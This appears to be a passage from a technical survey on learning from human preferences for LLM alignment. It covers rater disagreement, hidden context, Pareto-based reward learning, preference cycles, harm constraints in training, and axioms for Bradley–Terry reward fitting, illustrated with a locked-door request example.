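Repeating a question can average out people's slips, but it can't remove a lasting difference of opinion between two people. An agreement rate doesn't show which of these caused the disagreement. In *Safe RLHF*, crowdworkers agreed about helpfulness 69% of the time. That figure would result if they all had the same opinions and each slipped independently 19% of the time. It would also result if nobody slipped and 19% of people held the opposite opinion on each question.

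Asking the same person twice helps to separate lasting differences between people from inconsistency in each person's answers. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked raters twice how similar two responses were, and they repeated their exact rating in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, depending on the kind of similarity. The same test works for ratings of helpfulness or harm, although these numbers don't carry over. If two people agree with each other less often than each agrees with themselves, some of the difference between them is lasting.

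Judgements of harm seem to contain both correctable mistakes and lasting differences between raters. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) identifies two systematic mistakes by human raters and suggests that better training would probably reduce one of them, which comes from how harmful a conversation looks on the surface. *DisaBench* (2026) found more lasting differences among four people who rated disability-related harms. Their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4, and each gave the highest ratings to categories close to their own experience of disability, although they ranked the categories in almost the same order.

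A lasting difference in perceived harm can produce the same choices as a difference in weights. Suppose two raters both have a helpfulness weight of 0.6, but the second sees every gap in harmlessness as twice as large as the developer's scores show. The second rater's choices match a helpfulness weight of 0.6/(0.6 + 0.8), or 0.43, so they pick D, the locksmith reply, while the first rater picks B, the latch instructions. If the second rater had instead added one point to every harm rating, the gaps would not have changed and both raters would have picked B.

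These figures measure agreement about scores, not about trade-off weights. Two people can agree on how harmful the latch instructions are and still disagree about whether the help is worth the harm. The lower agreement on overall verdicts in *Safe RLHF* is consistent with people having different weights but doesn't prove that they do.

### Learning from people who differ

"Hidden context" is information that affects people's choices but is missing from the data. *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that hands people objects. Left-handed and right-handed people may want it to use different sides, but the learning system doesn't know which people are left-handed.

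An ordinary Bradley–Terry model gives each reply one score, regardless of who compared the replies. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that the resulting ranking matches the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often each beats the others. The proof covers models that can give any reply any score.

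The Borda count can go against a majority. Suppose 45% of raters have a helpfulness weight of 0.3, 55% have a weight of 0.6, and everyone compares every pair among B, C, D and E without error. Most raters prefer B to D. But averaged over all raters, D beats 1.90 of its three rivals and B beats only 1.65, so D gets the higher score. Adding A, the burglar's manual, which neither group ranks first, raises the averages to 2.65 for B and 2.35 for D, which puts B ahead.

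Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues avoid a single score by learning a set of reward functions. Their method, Pareto Optimal Preference Learning (POPL), treats each comparison as a test, which a reward function passes if it scores the preferred option higher. The method then works as follows:

1. It creates many random reward functions and shuffles the comparisons.
2. It goes through the comparisons in order and keeps only the functions that pass each one. If none of the remaining functions pass, it keeps them all and moves on.
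3. It saves a function that survives, then repeats the process with new shuffles until it has filled a new pool.
4. It makes small random changes to the functions in the pool and starts again.

If one group says "B over D" and another says "D over B", whichever label comes first in the shuffle eliminates the functions that are inconsistent with it. The final set should therefore contain weights on both sides of 0.5, whereas MPG-DPO would have collapsed to exactly 0.5. Keeping whole functions also preserves information about which opinions go together. Across the two groups, B is worth between 0.59 and 0.68 and D between 0.60 and 0.75, but a reader can't tell from those separate ranges that the people who value B most value D least.

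POPL's weakness is that it treats a mistaken label like the preference of a very small group. One mistaken label among 100 comes first in 1% of the shuffles, and if any functions agree with it, only those survive. The theorem behind the method, that each group's best policy is Pareto-optimal for the recorded comparisons, assumes no noise.

A developer with a diverse group of raters could include every rater's weights in the weight set. Leaving ties aside, one reply then dominates another exactly when every rater prefers it. The range from 0.3 to 0.6 could describe one unsure developer or many raters who are each sure of their own weights, and the same replies are undominated in both cases.

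### Weights that change with the request

A person's weights may also change from one request to the next. Huang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *SPA*, argue that keeping weights fixed regardless of the user's intent and the level of risk makes a system too cautious on some requests and dangerously permissive on others. They don't measure this, and their training method uses no human labels, so its results don't show how people's trade-offs vary either.

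*Improving Labeling Consistency* provides some indirect human evidence. Three raters failed to agree unanimously about the user's intent at a rate of 43 per 1,000 conversations for harassment, but 301 per 1,000 for non-violent crime. People are evidently less sure of the user's intent in some kinds of request, including the one about the locked door. But these figures don't measure how much helpfulness people would trade for harmlessness. A direct test would offer the same people the same trade, such as 0.4 of helpfulness for 0.4 of harmlessness, in requests about medicine, law and home security.

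Some apparent changes in weights are really changes in scores. Suppose the locked-out user adds that the house belongs to a former partner who has changed the locks. The harmlessness score of the latch instructions might then fall from 0.50 to 0.20. With the developer's original range of weights, D now beats B by 0.75 to 0.38 at one end and by 0.60 to 0.56 at the other, so the system gives a different answer with the same weights.

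The criticism therefore applies most strongly to developers who score replies without their context. If people's weights still vary when the scores are right, a developer can learn a separate set of possible weights for each kind of request, but will have fewer labels for learning each set. A single wide set would cover every kind of request, but the developer could rule out fewer replies with it.

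### Preference cycles

A group of people can have preferences that no single score represents, even if each of them follows the linear model perfectly. Consider three replies with made-up scores on three objectives:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Y | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Z | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Suppose three raters each care about a different column. Two of the three prefer Y to X, two prefer X to Z, and two prefer Z to Y. These majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle, which a reward model can't reproduce because the reply with the highest score can't lose to another.

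Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that a reward model can represent the majority's preferences if and only if those preferences contain no cycles. They also prove that, with at least three raters, the chance of a cycle quickly approaches one as the number of replies grows. This second result assumes that rankings come from a probability model in which any order of the replies can occur, so it does not measure how common cycles are in human data.

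Majority cycles can't occur when people weigh only two objectives linearly. For any pair of replies, the people who prefer one of them are all on the same side of some helpfulness weight, so the person with the median weight is always in the majority. The majority therefore ranks the replies as that person does. Clear majority cycles in human choices about helpfulness and harmlessness would mean that some people weren't using linear weights on those two scores.

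*Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) did find substantial cycles, but in the choices of language models acting as judges. Asking a judge to assess each criterion separately reduced the inconsistency but did not remove it. The paper cites psychological research by Tversky (1969), which linked cycles in people's choices to combining several qualities into one verdict.

One way to handle cycles is to let the model choose at random among several replies. Nash learning trains a model to win as many comparisons as it can against its strongest opponent. In the example, it would give X, Y and Z a third of the time each. Liu and colleagues prove that Nash learning produces a mixture exactly when no reply beats all the others by a majority, and present this as a way to preserve minority preferences. Each user still receives only one reply, though, as with the coin toss between B and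 D.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues extend the idea to several objectives with a solution they call the Maximum Entropy Blackwell Winner. For each criterion, a judge gives the probability $P$ that a reply from model $\pi$ beats one from a rival $\pi'$. The goal is to find the model with the highest value of

$$\min_{w}\,\min_{\pi'}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,w \cdot P(\pi \succ \pi') + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\,\big].$$

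The model has to do well under the least favourable weights $w$ and against the toughest rival. The last term stops the rival from moving too far from a reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Without it, a rival could exploit the worst criterion to make every model look bad. The criteria can differ from prompt to prompt, which also partly answers the complaint about context.

For any given prompt, the least favourable weights put all the weight on one criterion, because the expression is concave in the weights once the rival has made its best response. The training algorithm therefore only has to check the criteria one by one. By the same reasoning, a developer could restrict $w$ to an acceptable set and check only the rows of $W$. The published version allows every weighting, so a trivial criterion can have as much influence on a prompt as a serious one. This version outperformed its competitors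 in tests on models with three and seven billion parameters, but language models judged those tests too.

### A limit on harm instead of a price

In a weighted sum, a large enough gain in helpfulness can offset any loss of harmlessness. Huang and colleagues reject this for high-stakes requests, where they say even a marginal loss of harmlessness can be ethically unacceptable. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2021) point out in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* that a person who requires a minimum on each objective has a non-linear utility function, which no set of weights can express.

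Neither argument shows how many people think of harm as a limit. An experiment could test this by offering people more and more helpfulness in return for the same harm. Only someone who treats that harm as a limit would refuse every offer. The clinicians in *Preferred, Not Safer* sometimes chose the more harmful answer, but that doesn't show whether they would refuse a severe harm.

In *SPA*, the model grades its own replies, and the preferred reply in each training pair is the more harmless one, with helpfulness used only to break ties. By that rule, the bare refusal (helpfulness 0.05, harmlessness 0.95) beats the locksmith reply (0.40, 0.90). This is stricter than the stated aim of meeting a safety threshold and then maximising helpfulness. In practice, the rule is softened by a filter that keeps a prompt only if the model's revised reply scores higher than all its first attempts on both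 qualities, so many of the training pairs involve no trade-off.

Constrained training is closer to a real limit. MOPO, from Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, maximises one objective while keeping the others above thresholds that the developer can adjust. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, allow several objectives on each side. They maximise a weighted sum of some rewards, minus the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, subject to

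$$\mathbb{E}[R_j] \ge b_j$$

for each limited objective $j$. During training, the algorithm adds $\lambda_j R_j$ to the reward. It raises $\lambda_j$ while the model breaks the limit and lowers it when there is room to spare. In effect, $\lambda_j$ is a price on harm, but the algorithm finds it instead of the developer.

The limit applies to the average over prompts and replies rather than to each reply, and this makes a large difference. Suppose a system must maximise helpfulness while keeping average harmlessness at or above 0.62, ignoring the drift penalty. It should use B 70% of the time and D 30%, for an average helpfulness of 0.68. This is equivalent to trading the two qualities one for one, and most users get latch instructions that fall below the limit. If every reply has to score at least 0.62, the system picks C, the general account, which is not the best choice under any weights.

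Hayes and colleagues contrast a limit on a power plant's yearly emissions with a fine for every day above a set level. Severe harm from a single answer looks more like the case with daily fines.

A small change in the limit can also make the reply much less helpful. With a limit of 0.50 on each reply, the system sends B. At 0.51 it has to send C, and helpfulness falls from 0.80 to 0.60. At 0.63 it has to send D, and helpfulness falls to 0.40. Above 0.90, none of the five replies qualify. If the harmlessness scores can be off by 0.05, an error can easily move a reply from one side of the limit to the other. Harmlessness above the limit also doesn't count, so at 0.50 the system ignores D's large advantage in harmlessness over B. A developer who believes in limits therefore still needs weights to choose among the replies that pass.

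During training, the model and the weights that enforce the limits also react to each other, and with standard methods they can circle the solution or move away from it. The guarantee then covers only the average over training, whereas developers release the last version. Li, Ju and Shroff address this by predicting the next update before making the current one. They prove that the last version then converges to the best solution if training can reach any distribution of replies, and gets close to it for a real neural network. The proof also requires that at least one model meets every limit with some margin.

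### Learning the objectives from choices

Everything so far assumes that the developer knows which objectives matter and can score them. People's overall choices between replies can't supply that information by themselves, because each choice shows at most which reply is worth more in total, and many combinations of objectives and weights give the same totals.

Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, allow more informative answers. A rater can say that the first option is better, that the second is better, that they are equal, or that they are incomparable because each is better in a different way. The probability of each answer is proportional to $e^h$, with

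$$h_{\text{first}} = \frac{S}{2}, \quad h_{\text{second}} = -\frac{S}{2}, \quad h_{\text{equal}} = \alpha, \quad h_{\text{incomparable}} = \gamma\sqrt{d}\,\sigma + \beta.$$

Here $S$ is the sum of the differences on the $d$ objectives and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. The other symbols describe the rater's habits. With the scores for the locked-door replies multiplied by 10, and $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 1$, comparing D with B gives differences of −4 and 4, so $S$ is zero and the rater says "incomparable" 99% of the time. Comparing D with E gives differences of 0.5 and 1, and the most likely answer, at 37%, is that D is better.

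Even these answers may not identify the objectives. The formulas use only the sum and the spread of the differences, so any change that preserves both gives identical predictions. With two objectives, the only such change is to swap them, but with three there are infinitely many. For example, a developer can replace each objective with two thirds of the sum of the other two, minus one third of itself. A reply that was better by 3 on one objective and equal on the rest then becomes better by 2 on two objectives and worse by 1 on the third. The rater's answers would be just as probable, but the reply would no longer Pareto-dominate its rival.

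Drago and colleagues also assume the number of objectives is known, and point out that finding the smallest number that explains a set of comparisons is NP-hard. These results are about a mathematical model of a rater. In practice, they mean a developer should collect separate judgements on named qualities, as *BeaverTails* and HH-RLHF did, rather than try to recover the qualities from overall choices.

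Naming a quality doesn't ensure that people measure the same thing. In *Expert Evaluation*, experts rated how well replies handled boundaries and ethical disclaimers, and they agreed less than they would have by chance (alpha = −0.20). A weight on that score would be hard to interpret.

### Overriding a preference that everyone shares

A linear reward can go wrong even when the objectives are known and the raters make no mistakes. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove that a linear reward fitted with the Bradley–Terry model can rank a reply above another that every rater prefers to it. They prove the same for a broad class of similar methods.

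Their proof begins with three options with features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Suppose the features are detail and correctness. All raters want correctness, but 60% also like detail, with weights of (1, 1), and 40% strongly dislike it, with weights of (−2, 1). The first group ranks the options in the order listed and the second group ranks them in reverse, so each option beats the ones after it by 60% to 40%. The best-fitting reward spaces the three options evenly, which it can do with a weight of about 0.27 on detail and zero on correctness. A reply with 0.3 more correctness and 0.1 less detail is better for every rater, but the fitted reward scores it lower.

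The labels record which reply each person preferred but not why, and here the disagreement about detail obscures the shared preference for correctness. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the full proof adds near-copies of the original options so that the error appears among the options people actually compared. These copies are so similar to the originals that they hardly affect the fit.

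Ge, Halpern and colleagues also construct a voting-based rule that avoids the problem if a linear function can represent each rater's ranking. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that the failure persists even when the reward is a more flexible polynomial of limited degree, but disappears if the comparisons cover all directions evenly. Such coverage is hard to arrange when a language model writes the replies.

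Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, fitted a linear Bradley–Terry reward to rankings from 500 groups of five people at a time. Each person ranked four statements that a language model had written for a public deliberation. The fitted reward reversed 2.24% of the pairs on which all five people in a group agreed, and 22.71% of those on which only a majority agreed. A method designed to respect agreement reduced these figures to 0.44% and 1.72%.

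The failure is therefore real but fairly rare, occurring in about one unanimous pair in 45. The improvement is less informative than it looks, because the rewards used 768 features to rank 2,000 statements, and Nasipuri and colleagues counted errors on the same rankings they had used for fitting. A flexible enough linear function can match many rankings without describing how people made them. The features were also a numerical summary of the text, not scores for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

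Using a weight set can avoid this error. In the example, the better reply has a higher value under both groups' weights, (1, 1) and (−2, 1), so a developer who keeps both will discard the worse reply whatever the split between the groups. But the developer has to know both groups' weights, and can't learn them from a single pool of anonymous labels.
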